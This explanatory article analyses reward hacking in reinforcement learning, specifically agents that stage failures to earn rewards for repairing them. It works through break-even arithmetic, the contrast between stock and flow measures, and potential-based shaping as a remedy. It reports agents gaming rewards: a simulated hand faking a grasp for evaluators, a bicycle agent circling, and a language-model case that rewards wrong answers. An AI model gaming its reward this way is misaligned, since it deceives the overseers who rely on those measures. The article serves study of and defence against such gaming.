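# Learning agents that create a problem in order to be rewarded for solving it

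## What does it mean for an agent to create the problem it is rewarded for solving?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher scores. Designers often reward the program for an improvement, such as clearing a mess or mending a fault. If the program can also cause the problem, it can get a high score by repeatedly causing it and fixing it.

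The usual example is a cleaning robot. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, ask how to judge a machine that vacuums a dirty floor. They first propose measuring how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that people who set such measures often get what they ask for: "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. They add that the real aim is to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

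The robot example reappeared two decades later in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) use one office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of failure. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up messes, they write, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward."

Both examples are thought experiments. Amodei and colleagues call their robot fictional, and Russell and Norvig offer theirs as an aside. The examples establish that an incentive exists, but they are no evidence that any machine has ever followed it. In Russell and Norvig's example, an outside observer uses the measure to judge the agent, whose program need not contain it. In Amodei and colleagues' 2016 version, training uses the measure to change the robot's behaviour, so a bad measure helps to produce the agent rather than only misjudging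 it.

### How an agent learns from reward

The *agent* is whatever does the choosing: the software that controls a robot, a player in a video game, a language model that edits code. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Its learned rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy so that total reward grows over an episode, meaning one game or one shift. If the rewards in an episode are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total (the "return") is

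G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Because training works on the sum, an action that earns nothing, or even costs a little, can still be worth taking if it opens the way to enough reward afterwards. Carrying dirt indoors is such an action, provided the dirt is cheap to fetch and worth enough to remove.

Rewards can be *dense*, spread over many steps, or *sparse*, given only rarely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in learning systems, describes a home robot with a dense reward. The robot learns to put away a mug, and gets positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to its goal, such as the sink, and negative reward for breaking it. A chess program that gets +1 for a win and nothing before the end has a sparse reward.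 Sparse rewards tend to be closer to what the designer wants, but an untrained agent that acts more or less at random may never receive one. Dharna and colleagues note that full victory in the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that a reward for it alone gives an agent no usable signal, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead.

Designers address the difficulty with *shaping*, which adds extra reward to the real objective to make learning faster. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes shaping as giving the agent some reward on the way to solving a task, rather than only for the final outcome. The designer means the extra reward as a hint, but it counts like any other reward in the sum above. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can change which policy is best, unless it has a particular mathematical form. For a designer who wants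 a tidy office, a point for each mess cleaned is an obvious shaping reward. It is also a *corrective reward*, one that the agent receives when it reduces or removes a bad condition.

Earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the term "specification gaming", and by 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. In one, an agent was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked as intended. Reward hacking is a much wider class than the dirt-carrying robot's behaviour, because it includes cases like this one, where the agent did not create a problem to solve.

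Rewarding a machine for the weight of dirt it removes goes wrong because of Goodhart's law, which Amodei and colleagues list among the sources of reward hacking. A measure that tracks the goal under ordinary circumstances stops tracking it once something optimises the measure hard. The amount of dirt removed is a decent guide to cleanliness as long as the dirt comes from elsewhere. Once the machine can supply its own dirt, it can remove a great deal and still leave the building dirtier than it would have been without the machine.

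### Three conditions for a staged failure

A *staged failure* is a failure that the agent causes because its repair brings reward. The term applies when three conditions hold together:

1. The agent's own action causes the problem, and the problem would not otherwise have arisen.
2. The repair earns reward.
3. The behaviour would fade if the repair no longer earned reward.

An observer can check the first two by watching the agent and reading its reward function. The third takes more work to check because it is a claim about what causes the agent's behavior.

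The third condition is needed because agents cause problems for many reasons besides the reward for solving them. Amodei and colleagues imagine their robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Suppose it then sweeps up the shards and is rewarded for clearing a mess. The robot caused the problem and earned reward for the repair, but if it broke the vase only to clean faster, it would go on breaking vases without that reward. Similarly, a clumsy beginner that drops things and is rewarded for picking them up meets the first two conditions but not the third.

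The best test is an *ablation*, in which the researcher retrains the agent with one component removed, here the reward for repairs, and keeps everything else the same. If agents trained with that reward tip over far more bins than agents trained without it, the reward is causing the tipping. The researcher should compare how often the agents cause the problem rather than how often they repair it, because an agent that earns nothing for repairs may never learn to make them. Training also involves chance, so one run of each kind is weak evidence. Removing the reward may also make the agent less skilled overall, and it would then tip over more bins by accident, which would hide part of the difference.

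Without an ablation, changes over the course of training can hint at whether failures are accidental or staged. Accidents should become rarer as an agent gains skill, while staged failures should become more common. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, since an agent may also take more risks as it improves and so cause more accidents.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a closely related test for intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if the money came anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it,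 because he would still want to burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Bob's question also applies to the robot. Would it still haul in dirt if it received the full day's points for cleaning whether or not there was anything to clean? For a learning agent, this is equivalent to removing the points, at least when every shift has the same length, because a reward it receives regardless of what it does cannot favour one action over another.

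Ward and colleagues allow for an agent that acts for several reasons at once, like a donor who wants to help people, look generous and get the tax deduction. A robot might likewise tip bins partly for the cleaning points and partly because the bins block its route. Removing the points would then make the tipping less frequent without ending it, so the third condition requires only that the behaviour fade, not that it vanish. Ward and colleagues also give one definition based on the agent's own beliefs and another based purely on behaviour. They show that the two agree when the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it adapts well when circumstances change. A policy that has stopped learning does not adapt in this way, so if the points stop after training has ended, the robot will keep tipping bins. The third condition is therefore about what training without the reward would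 produce.

None of this requires conscious intention, a plan or a wish to deceive, despite the word "intentionally" in the 2016 sentence. Suppose that early in training the robot moves almost at random, bumps into a bin, sweeps up the spill, and finishes the shift with more points than usual. A simple learning algorithm does not identify which actions led to the extra points, so it makes every action from that shift slightly more likely, including the bump. Over thousands of shifts, these changes cancel out for irrelevant actions, which occur as often in poor shifts as in good ones, but the bump keeps being reinforced because the extra points depend on it. Training therefore reinforces the whole sequence of bump, spill and sweep.

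*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of language models that write software, makes the general point that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it reinforces a real solution. Dharna and colleagues describe NetHack agents that camped in the early levels and killed monsters for score. They write that the agents did not know this was undesirable and were maximising the feedback they got. An agent that reasons in words might plan the scheme beforehand. That would also be a staged failure, and probably a more worrying one, but the definition does not require planning.

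### Three look-alikes

Several other behaviours earn reward for repairs without meeting all the conditions. Removing the reward would probably make each of them fade too, so an ablation alone is not enough to distinguish them from a staged failure, and one has to examine what the agent did to its environment.

*Letting a problem return.* A robot earns a point for each puddle it mops up under a dripping tap. It could turn the tap off, but it mops all day instead. The tap would have dripped without the robot, so the robot did not cause the problem and the first condition fails. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents let enemy shields regrow so that they could damage them again. Causing a problem can be hard to distinguish from allowing it, particularly when the agent has to take extra steps to leave the tap running, but it is usually clear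 whether the problem would have arisen without the agent.

*Undoing one's own progress.* If the robot with the mug gains points for every step towards the sink and loses none for walking away, it can approach the sink, back off, and approach again for as long as the episode lasts. It is then rewarded repeatedly for the same progress. This is the case most similar to a staged failure, and anyone who counts the retreat as a new problem could say that it meets all three conditions.

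The textbook example has changed from one pattern to the other. In a later edition of the chapter, again called *Intelligent Agents*, the warning appears in the main text, and the agent cleans up the dirt already there, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it again, instead of fetching dirt from outside. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2024) still use this version, giving the agent one point per square cleaned.

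The two cases are worth distinguishing because they can do different amounts of harm. If the agent from the later edition stops halfway through its cycle, the floor is at worst as dirty as it was at the beginning. If the 1995 agent stops at the same point, the building has more dirt in it than it would have had without the robot. An agent that stages a failure puts at risk something that was in good order, and it may not manage the repair.

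An agent can fake both the problem and the repair, or only the repair. Suppose a maintenance program earns a point for each fault report it closes. It opens a report on a machine that works, then closes it a minute later without repairing anything. In a hypothetical example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot fakes only the repair by covering a mess with material it cannot see through. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real experiment in which human evaluators judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object.

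In a staged failure, the damage and the repair are both real, which makes the behaviour harder to catch by inspection. An inspector who visits the machine after each report will soon catch the maintenance program. But an inspector who checks on the robot that carries in dirt will find that there was dirt and that the robot removed it, and will catch the robot only by asking where the dirt came from.

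## When does causing and repairing a problem earn more than leaving things alone?

Bringing in dirt and cleaning it up again both take time and effort. An agent gains from causing a problem and repairing it only if the reward for the repair makes up for that time and effort and exceeds what the agent could have earned in the same time by other means.

### The break-even condition

Five quantities decide whether staging pays:

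- r is the reward for one repair.
- p is the penalty for causing the problem.
- c is the effort of the whole cycle, from causing the problem to finishing the repair, in units of reward.
- T is the length of the cycle in steps.
- v is the most reward per step that the agent could get by doing something else, including nothing.

Staging failures earns more than the alternative when

(r − p − c) / T > v

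The top of the fraction is the profit from one cycle. Dividing by T turns it into a rate, which matters because the agent can start again as soon as it finishes. A cycle that makes 6 points in four steps is better than one that makes 10 in twenty. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) gives a more formal reason for using rates. In a task that never ends, undiscounted totals grow without limit, so they can't be used to rank policies. Researchers therefore compare policies by their "gain", which *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes as the average reward per step once the system reaches a steady state.

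Suppose a robot looks after a room with one bin. It gets 10 points for each mess it cleans up and loses 1 point for each step on which it works. It can tip the bin over, stand it up again, fetch a brush and sweep the rubbish back in, which takes four steps. If the room is clean and the robot does nothing, it earns 0. Here r = 10, p = 0, c = 4, T = 4 and v = 0, so staging earns

(10 − 0 − 4) / 4 = 1.5 points per step.

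Over a shift of 400 steps, the robot that keeps tipping the bin collects 600 points, and the robot that leaves the bin alone collects none. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 for each spill, tipping the bin earns (10 − 10 − 4) / 4 = −1 per step, and the robot does better to stand still. The break-even penalty is 6, because the robot's effort already subtracts 4 points from each reward of 10.

Only penalties in the reward function count towards p and c. If the rubbish ruins the carpet every time, but the reward function has no term for carpets, p is still zero. The condition also concerns only which policy is best. An agent in training may never find a cycle that earns more than leaving things alone, and it may temporarily learn one that earns less.

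A one-time penalty has little effect over a long run. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes that without discounting, temporary rewards don't affect which policies are best, because the long-run average dominates. The same applies to temporary penalties. Suppose the bin is in a locked cupboard and the robot loses 100 points for breaking the lock. At 1.5 points per step, it earns them back in 67 steps and loses nothing more for the broken lock, so the penalty would deter it only in a shorter episode.

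An exercise in Russell and Norvig's textbook asks students to show that, when only a fixed number of steps count, the best action may depend on the time as well as on the state of the room. For example, when the robot with the bin has three steps left in its shift, it cannot complete a cycle, so tipping the bin would only waste effort.

### How delay changes the sum

So far a point later has been worth as much as a point now. A discount factor γ below 1 usually weakens the incentive, because the robot has to make the mess before it can clean it up. The penalty falls on the first step and counts in full. The reward arrives on the fourth step and counts for only γ³ of its value. The discounted profit from one cycle is

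10γ³ − p − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)

where the bracket is the effort. As long as doing nothing earns 0, staging pays whenever this is positive.

With no penalty, staging a problem earns more than leaving things alone unless γ is below about 0.6, which is very heavy discounting. With a penalty of 5, the result is much more sensitive to γ. The robot gains 1 point per cycle without discounting and about 0.76 at γ = 0.99, but it loses about 0.14 at γ = 0.95. It breaks even at about γ = 0.956. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) discusses such thresholds in general: in an environment whose states keep recurring, discounting is sure to favour the same policies as the long-run average reward only if γ is high enough, and how high depends on the environment.

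The longer the repair takes, the weaker the incentive. If the reward came a hundred steps after the spill, at γ = 0.99 its 10 points would count for about 3.7 when the robot was choosing whether to tip the bin.

But discounting strengthens the incentive if the penalty comes last. Suppose a supervisor inspects the room at the end of the shift and only then deducts 10 points for each spill. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a spill 200 steps before the inspection is discounted to about 1.3 points. The robot gets its reward long before the inspection, so it gains from staging the spill even though the penalty is nominally as large as the reward.

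At γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward for its next action. Tipping the bin loses the agent 1 point, and no later reward can make that worthwhile. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents this way to avoid reward hacking that takes several steps. On its own, this setting would also give the robot no reason to fetch a brush for a real spill, so the proposal adds rewards for actions approved for their longer-term value.

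### Stock and flow measures

The robot's 10 points per mess are a *flow measure*, which scores how much the agent has fixed. A *stock measure* scores how good the state is. Russell and Norvig recommend a stock measure for their vacuum cleaner, with one point for each clean square at each time step and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. *CS143*, an artificial intelligence course at Drake University, lists both one point per square cleaned and one point per clean square per time step, minus one per move.

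Suppose the robot with the bin now earns 1 point for each step that ends with the floor clean, and nothing for cleaning itself. If it leaves a clean room alone, it earns 1 point per step, so v rises from 0 to 1. If it tips the bin, the floor is dirty for three steps and clean again at the end of the fourth. The robot earns 1 point per cycle and loses 4 for effort, for an average of −0.75 per step. Even with no penalty for effort, the average would be only 0.25.

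In a room that stays clean by itself, the robot earns 1 on every step by doing nothing. Since it can never earn more than 1 on a step, no way of making and clearing messes, however clever, can earn more in total. Any step on which the room is dirty loses reward that later steps cannot make up, whatever the discount factor.

It is not always obvious which kind of measure a designer has written. In *The Vacuum World*, a simulated room in old course code from the University of Washington, the stated scoring rule is 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus 1 for each step and minus 1,000 if the machine does not return home. The program counts the pieces of dirt inside the machine, although the rule's wording suggests a flow measure. *The basic environment simulator code*, from the same course, recalculates the score after every step and overwrites the old one, so only the count at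 the end matters. A helper file by Norvig removes each piece of dirt from the floor when it goes into the machine, so a piece can count only once.

Suppose the machine is back home after 40 steps with five pieces of dirt inside. Its score is 500 − 40 = 460. If it could drop one piece and suck it up again, it would still hold five pieces after 42 steps, so collecting the same dirt twice would earn nothing and lower its score to 458. If it could instead leave the room and come back ten steps later with a new, sixth piece, its score would rise to 600 − 50 = 550.

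Under this scoring rule, the agent in the textbook's later edition therefore gains nothing by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again, but the 1995 agent still gains by carrying dirt in from outside. The rule measures a stock, but it counts the dirt in the machine, when the goal is a clean floor. The machine can't exploit this in the simulation because the room has walls and the program scatters dirt only once, at the start, giving each free square a one-in-four chance of being dirty.

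Butterick's *python sources*, a copy of later code for the textbook, includes a simpler room scored with a true flow measure. The machine gets 10 points each time it sucks up dirt and loses 1 for each move. It keeps the points even if the floor gets dirty again. If a programmer added an action for dropping dirt, the machine could stay on one square, dropping dirt and sucking it up again, and earn 10 points every two steps. The same behaviour would earn nothing under the older scoring rule.

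A middle course is to reward changes in a stock measure, adding points when the state improves and deducting equally when it gets worse. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents to gather evidence from a series of images, while a checking program tracks which parts of the task have valid evidence. The agents gain reward when this measure of progress rises and lose reward when it falls. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent which loses progress and then regains it gets no net reward for progress, and is still penalized for any errors along the way. In the break-even condition, this amounts to setting p equal to r. Without discounting, the agent's only loss is then its effort, as in the example with a penalty of 10. The rule is a form of potential-based shaping.

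Rewarding the state at every step can give an unfinished task a higher score than a finished one, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary agents. One completes everything except the final answer on its first step, then waits without ever answering. The other makes steady progress and finishes on the last step. If the task has ten equal parts and the agents have ten steps, the first scores 9 and the second 5.5. This comparison makes the measure look a little worse than it is, because the waiting agent would score even more if it answered on the last step. But if answering ends the episode, the measure rewards putting the answer off. Rewarding the state at every step is better suited to tasks with no finishing point, such as keeping a floor clean, than to tasks that are supposed to end.

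### Circumstances that create or remove the incentive

A flow measure is harmless if the agent cannot cause the problem. Russell and Norvig say that what is rational for an agent depends partly on the actions available to it, and the machine in their two-square example can only move left, move right or suck. The older course code also restricts the machine's actions. Its general grid world, *grid-env.lisp*, lets agents grab and release objects. The vacuum world is built on this grid world but replaces these actions with its own list (suck, forward, turn and shut off), and the simulator carries out only actions on the list.

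Even with a short list of actions, however, an agent may be able to earn reward by causing a problem, because an ordinary action can sometimes cause one by accident. An exercise in Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence* applies "Murphy's law" to a vacuum cleaner. A quarter of the time, sucking fails to remove dirt from a dirty square, or deposits dirt on a clean one. The exercise gives no reward for cleaning and only counts how many moves and sucks the machine needs. But suppose the machine earned 10 points per square cleaned and lost 1 per action. Standing on a clean square, it would need four sucks on average to make the square dirty and one and a third to clean it again. The net gain would be 4⅔ points per cycle, or 0.875 per step, so the machine would benefit from repeatedly sucking on a clean floor even though it has no separate action for dumping dirt.

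The incentive is also much smaller if the reward does not repeat. If the robot with the bin were rewarded only for cleaning up the first mess of its shift, it would still gain 6 points by staging one spill, but it would have no reason to stage a second. The drawback is that it would also get no reward for cleaning up any real spill after that.

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) uses a less severe limit for tasks in which the agent has to go round a loop of stages. The agent earns a reward once for each piece of progress, and can earn it again only after reaching a designated state that counts as success, so repeating part of the loop without reaching that state earns nothing extra. The limit works only if the designer wants the agent to keep reaching that state.

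Whether staging is the best choice also depends on whether there are real problems to solve. Suppose the robot earns 8 points for clearing a real spill, which takes one step to fetch the brush and one to sweep. That is 4 points per step, compared with 1.5 from tipping the bin, so the robot should clear any real spills first. Once the room is clean, v drops back to 0 and staging becomes the best thing to do.

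If a real spill occurs every 20 steps, a robot that only clears real spills averages 0.4 points per step. It is idle for 18 of those 20 steps, which is enough time for four staged cycles, and these would raise its average to 1.6. The value of v should therefore be what the robot could otherwise earn in the steps a staged cycle takes, which here is zero, rather than its overall average of 0.4. A more skilful robot clears real spills faster and has more idle time, so its incentive to stage spills can grow as it improves.

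The University of Minnesota lecture slides *Rational Agents* include the question of whether a simple cleaning program, judged by a measure that penalises dirty rooms, is still rational if dirt never reappears, always reappears, reappears 30% of the time, or reappears at a fixed rate that the agent does not know. Under a flow measure, the same variations would determine how much real work there is. A machine never runs out of dirt if it always comes back, but if it never does, then after one pass over the floor the machine can earn more only by making a mess.

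The repair also has to be reliable enough. Suppose the robot's sweeping works only three times in four, but it can try again, and each retry takes one more step. A cycle then takes 4⅓ steps on average, and staging still earns about 1.3 points per step. If the robot instead gets only one attempt, and a failed attempt leaves a permanent stain, the expected reward falls from 10 to 7.5 and the profit to 0.875 per step. That is still better than doing nothing, so the robot should keep tipping the bin, leaving a new stain every 16 steps on average. The designer would have to deduct more than 14 points per stain to remove the incentive.

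## Why do frequent rewards for improvement invite the pattern?

The robot with the bin could gain from its own messes because it earned points for clearing them and lost none for making them. Designers can easily create such a reward when they want to encourage an untrained agent. The agent makes little progress at first, so they reward any progress it makes. They may not realize that it could undo that progress and be rewarded for making it again.

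### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing alone took a long time to learn. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that chose at each step how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. The longest of its first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An agent that falls this often is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck.

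Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress during the agent's ride to the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a paper of the same name. At first, the agent earned reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. Their account also implies the remedy, which is to penalise the agent for riding away from the goal.

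The bicycle can earn more by circling than by arriving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If the goal is far off, one lap of a circle with a radius of 35 metres brings the bicycle about 70 metres closer and then takes it 70 metres back, so it earns about 70 points for 220 metres of riding. A straight ride earns points about three times as fast, but only until the bicycle reaches the goal. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, the straight ride earns 1,000 points, and a bicycle that keeps circling passes that total after about 3,140 metres. A prize for arriving only delays the point at which circling earns more. Discounting favours the straight ride because its points come sooner.

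The reward may not have been the only cause of the circling. A bicycle that leans steadily into a turn might be easier to keep upright than one that rides straight. The circling is also not a clear case of a staged failure, because the bicycle only undoes its own progress, as the vacuum cleaner does when it dumps its dirt back on the floor.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball. According to the retelling in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. This example fits the pattern less well than the bicycle does, because nothing gets worse between touches and the robot has no bad condition to repair. It just repeats an event that the designer took as a sign of progress. In both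 cases, though, the agent earns reward for a step forward and can reverse that step without penalty.

### Paid gains and free losses

Let Φ(s) be a score for how good a state s is, such as the distance to the goal in metres with a minus sign in front. Such a score is a *potential function*. If s′ is the state after the next step, a reward that pays for gains and ignores losses is

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

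When an agent returns to the state it started from, its gains and losses in Φ must cancel. If the reward counts only the gains, the agent earns as much as it lost along the way. A robot that does 10 points of damage and repairs all of it earns 10 points, and one that does 50 points of damage and repairs it earns 50, so the reward increases with the damage as long as the robot can still repair it. In the break-even condition, p is zero and r is the size of the damage. If the designer penalizes losses at half the rate used to reward gains, the agent still earns half as much as it would with no penalty. A reward for healing in the game Pokémon would have the same fault if losing health carried no penalty.

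In an example from Klassen's slides, four positions lie in a row, and the move from the last one to the goal earns 100 points. Every other move, forward or back, loses 1 point, so going straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for each of the three forward moves between positions, the direct route earns 106. But each of those forward moves now earns a net 2 points, while a move back still loses only 1, so the agent gains a point every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can always earn more by delaying its arrival at the goal.

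### Why frequency makes it worse

A rare reward can also be given for gains with no penalty for losses. Suppose the robot earned its 10 points only when it restored a whole building from filthy to clean, and dirtying and cleaning the building took 200 steps. At 1 point of effort per step, the robot would lose 190 points on each cycle. A much larger reward would let it gain points again, but it could complete only two cycles in a 400-step shift. With a reward for each bin, it can complete a hundred cycles in the same time and gain points on every one.

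Frequent rewards also make the cycle easier to discover. Suppose an untrained robot picks at random among five actions, and to complete the cycle it must tip the bin over, stand it up, fetch the brush and sweep, in that order. It will do this about once in 625 tries. If the designer adds a point for standing a fallen bin up, the robot earns its first reward after two correct actions, which happens about once in 25 tries. It then tips bins and rights them more often. Each time, it is two actions away from the larger reward for sweeping, so it finds the rest of the cycle sooner too.

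Shaping is supposed to work this way. Rewarding the parts of a long sequence makes the whole sequence learnable, but it can also teach a sequence that nobody wanted. The bicycle agent had an even easier start than the robot. Roughly half of all directions lead closer to a distant goal, so even a 7-metre ride could earn some reward. With the invented numbers above, an agent that discounts future rewards at all would do better to ride most of the way to the goal before circling. The real agent circled around its starting point, which suggests that it had settled into a rewarded habit it learned early in training.

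Designers of language models face the same choice between frequent and sparse rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that the chance of finding a correct solution by luck falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. Researchers therefore add rewards for progress at each step, and others for format, length or style. The survey warns that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. But it also notes that a model trained on sparse rewards can be right for the wrong reasons.

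The survey describes shaping as working "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but the bicycle's bonus did substantially alter it. A mathematical result from the year after the bicycle paper shows a way to give shaping rewards, even at every step, that avoids this problem.

### Shaping that gives loops no advantage

Ng and colleagues consider a shaping reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

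where γ is the discount factor. They prove that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential function Φ the designer chooses. If the agent moves to a better state, F is usually positive. If it moves back, F takes the gain away again.

To see why a loop earns nothing extra, suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, … , sₙ. Its discounted shaping reward is

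[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus when the agent arrives and once with a minus when it leaves. The two terms have the same weight and cancel, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a loop, the agent ends where it began, so sₙ and s₀ are the same state s, and the total is

−(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

An agent that stands still in s gets γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s) at every step. Over n steps, its discounted total is

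−(1 − γ)Φ(s) × (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

which is exactly what the loop earned. It makes no difference how many steps the loop has, or how far the potential falls and rises on the way.

In the example of the robot with the bin, say the clean room has a potential of 10 and the dirty room 0, with γ = 0.99. The robot loses 10 points when it tips the bin. It gets 9.9 back on the fourth step, when it has swept up, but discounting reduces this to 9.61, so its net loss is 0.39 points. A robot that leaves the room alone loses 0.1 points on each of the four steps, which is also 0.39 after discounting. The shaping reward therefore no longer favours either robot, and the one that tips the bin gains nothing for its extra work.

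Klassen applies the same idea to the row of four positions, without discounting. Each move forward still earns a bonus of 3 points, but each move back now loses 3 more points than before. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added shaping. Every route from the first position to the goal collects 9 extra points in total, so the bonus no longer affects which route is best.

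Potential-based shaping can reward an agent for standing still without favouring idleness over reaching the goal. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99, a bicycle that stands still 100 metres from the goal earns 1 point of shaping reward per step. If it stays there for ever, its discounted total approaches 100 points. A bicycle that rides from there to the goal, where the potential is 0, earns a discounted total of 100 points by any route, so the real reward for arriving decides between the two.

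The full proof extends this to every choice the agent can make. An action's value is the reward it brings plus the best discounted total the agent can get afterwards. Klassen shows that shaping changes this value by −Φ(s), where s is the state in which the agent chooses. Because s is the same for every action the agent could choose, shaping subtracts the same amount from each action's value and doesn't change their ranking. It also subtracts this amount from the total for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

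A designer who leaves γ out of the formula and rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has in effect added (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward at every step. This extra term is a small stock measure. It still gives a robot in a clean room no reason to make a mess, but it could make an agent stay in a good state when it should finish the task.

Many learning algorithms estimate how much each action is worth and correct those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potential function makes the same updates as a learner that receives the shaping reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable. A poor guess can slow the learner down, but it does not change the learner's goal.

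The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which a designer rarely knows. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only marginal gains in learning speed. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

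The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also has a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, which never changes the best policy, any change that is not potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes more about the task. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore cannot rule out failure, though some of these changes are safe in particular tasks. For example, giving a robot ten points for each mess it cleans up is harmless if it has no way of making one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by working out all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, so someone who knows the task well has more freedom to change the reward.

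### Where the guarantee stops

The 1999 proof covers tasks that never end and tasks that always end in the same final state. Forbes and colleagues explain that many tasks fit neither description. If an episode can end in different states, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), where N is the last step, depends on where the agent stops. The agent still earns nothing extra from loops, but it can gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

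Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, so the leftover potential counts in full, and the model usually controls when its response ends. Suppose a model gets 5 points for a correct answer, and the potential is the number of reasoning steps that a checking program has accepted. A wrong answer with eight accepted steps then earns 8 points, more than the 7 earned by a correct answer with two accepted steps.

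Forbes and colleagues credit the standard remedy to Grzes (2017), who sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The last step then subtracts any progress reward the agent still has, so the wrong response now earns 0 and the right one 5. With γ = 1, every response to a given prompt gets the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀). This kind of shaping therefore cannot affect training methods that compare responses only by their total reward. It can help only methods that give credit to individual steps.

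Potentials that change over time need care too. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), whose result Forbes and colleagues summarise, showed that the guarantee survives if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent was in it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The cancellation works only because the amount added when the agent arrives equals the amount subtracted when it leaves. This can fail if the designer updates the potential during training and uses the latest version for both terms. Suppose the robot cleans the room while a clean room is worth 10. An update then lowers that to 4, so the robot loses only 4 when it tips the bin. Ignoring discounting, it has gained 6 points from the loop. One such update will not teach it much, but a potential that keeps shifting, particularly in response to the agent's own behaviour, could let the agent gain from such loops repeatedly.

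Researchers have made mistakes with these extensions. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to turn an arbitrary shaping reward into a potential-based one by learning a potential that depends on both the agent's state and its actions. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) later proved that the method does not preserve the best policy in general. The first action of an episode remains optimal, but later actions may be suboptimal. Behboudian and colleagues proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero during training, which restores the guarantee but removes the shaping reward's help.

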